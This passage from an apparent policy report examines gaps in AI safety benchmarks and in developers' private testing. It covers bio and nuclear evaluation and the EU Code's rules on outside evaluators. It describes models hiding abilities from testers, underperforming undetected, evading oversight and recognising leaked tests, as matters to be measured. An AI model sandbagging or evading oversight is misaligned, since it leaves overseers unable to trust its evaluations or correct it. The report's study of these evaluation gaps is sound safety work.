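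All three raters hold positions at the Future of Life Institute and had access to AI-written critiques of the studies while rating them, so their judgements were not fully independent. But any bias from the institute's campaigning would presumably have made the verdicts stronger. The researchers also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking positive results. The verdicts were still weak, so I am more inclined to trust them as a description of the evidence.

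### Why the tests are missing

Purpose best explains why the six benchmarks in the audit leave out dangerous capabilities. MMLU was designed to measure academic knowledge, and BBQ was designed to measure bias. Grading difficulty can't explain why they leave out weapons, because a multiple-choice question about a toxin is as easy to grade as one about the French Revolution. WMDP, which was designed to measure hazardous knowledge, uses the same multiple-choice format.

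Designers who do want to measure dangerous capabilities face other obstacles. In biology, publishing a test can be dangerous, because a realistic test of whether a model can give weapons-makers useful help may have to contain that help in its answer key. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, which makes it safer but less direct. The other obstacle is cost, which explains why developers don't repeat Active Site's eight-week trial for every model.

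Publishing a test of whether a model can evade oversight causes a different problem. The test may end up in a later model's training data, and a model that recognises it may behave differently. Keeping such a test secret therefore mainly protects its validity. Emmerson and colleagues leave the original wording of their items out of the final scores for a similar reason.

The nuclear gap is the clearest case of secrecy, but developers give different reasons for it. OpenAI said it could not fully study the subject outside a classified setting. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) states that the company didn't evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, and cites strong international controls on weapons as a reason to consider the general risk of misuse low. Cohere rejects nuclear and radiological risks altogether, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025).

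How much the missing test matters depends on why it is missing. It matters little if controls on nuclear material would stop an attacker whatever a model told him, but it may matter a lot if the only problem is that the knowledge is classified, in which case only a government can build the test. The nuclear questions in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* come from existing science benchmarks, textbooks and course materials. Outsiders can check such questions, but a high score shows only that a model has learned reactor physics, not that it could supply what the textbooks leave out.

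The main obstacle to testing for loss of control is the lack of an agreed threat model. OpenAI gives this as its reason for not tracking long-range autonomy or self-replication. Uuk and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they found that the usual definition of goal misgeneralisation mixes several kinds of failure. Testers can't decide what to put in a test until they know which failure leads to harm. Testing is also expensive because a model needs a long run in a realistic environment to show what it can do alone, but testers with a larger budget would still not know what that environment should contain.

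Outsiders often can't tell why a developer has left out a danger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that most developers track two to four risk areas and don't explain why they exclude others. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for documenting their reasons. Without that documentation, a developer that leaves out a danger because testing is expensive would look the same as one that has analysed the danger and dismissed it.

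### Private tests and what outsiders can check

Private testing fills several of the audit's gaps. METR found that developers' safety policies commit them to testing for dangers that include biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI research. What the companies and their evaluators published in 2026 shows how far they have got:

| Gap | Private testing | What outsiders can check |
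|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | OpenAI's and SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra | Scores, and some of OpenAI's passing marks |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI's attacks on a browser and an operating system | A separate government test that supports OpenAI's rating |
| AI research | METR's assessment inside Anthropic | METR's estimate, but not most of the evidence it found most informative |
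| Evading oversight | OpenAI's tests of whether Astra could underperform undetected | OpenAI's own account of the result |
| Self-replication | A research category at OpenAI | No threshold to compare a result with |
| Nuclear weapons | Not tracked by OpenAI | Almost nothing |

Cyber capability is the only capability listed for which an outside body has published its own strong test of the same models. To judge whether a model can evade oversight, readers have to trust the company that built it. This is a concern because a developer that finds its model can hide its abilities from testers also has reason to doubt its other test results.

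The Code gives regulators more access than the public. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results and provide them if the EU's AI Office asks. They have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to deal with systemic risks. They may also remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public may therefore learn that a company tested for loss of control, but not what the model had to do in the test.

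Independent evaluators are supposed to make up for this. The Code requires signatories to use them unless they can't find qualified ones or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Evaluators should get a version of the model with few safeguards and enough time to test it. The Code's example of enough time is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. SecureBio had 15 business days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, but it already had many of its tests and may not have needed 20.

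The exemption for similar models makes the gaps in benchmarks more important. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", and the company must have no other reason to expect a materially greater risk. A qualifying model needs no outside evaluation or published summary. If there is a good quick test of hazardous knowledge but none of evading oversight, a model could get much better at evading oversight and still pass the benchmark comparison. The Code would then require outside evaluation only if the company noticed the improvement some other way.
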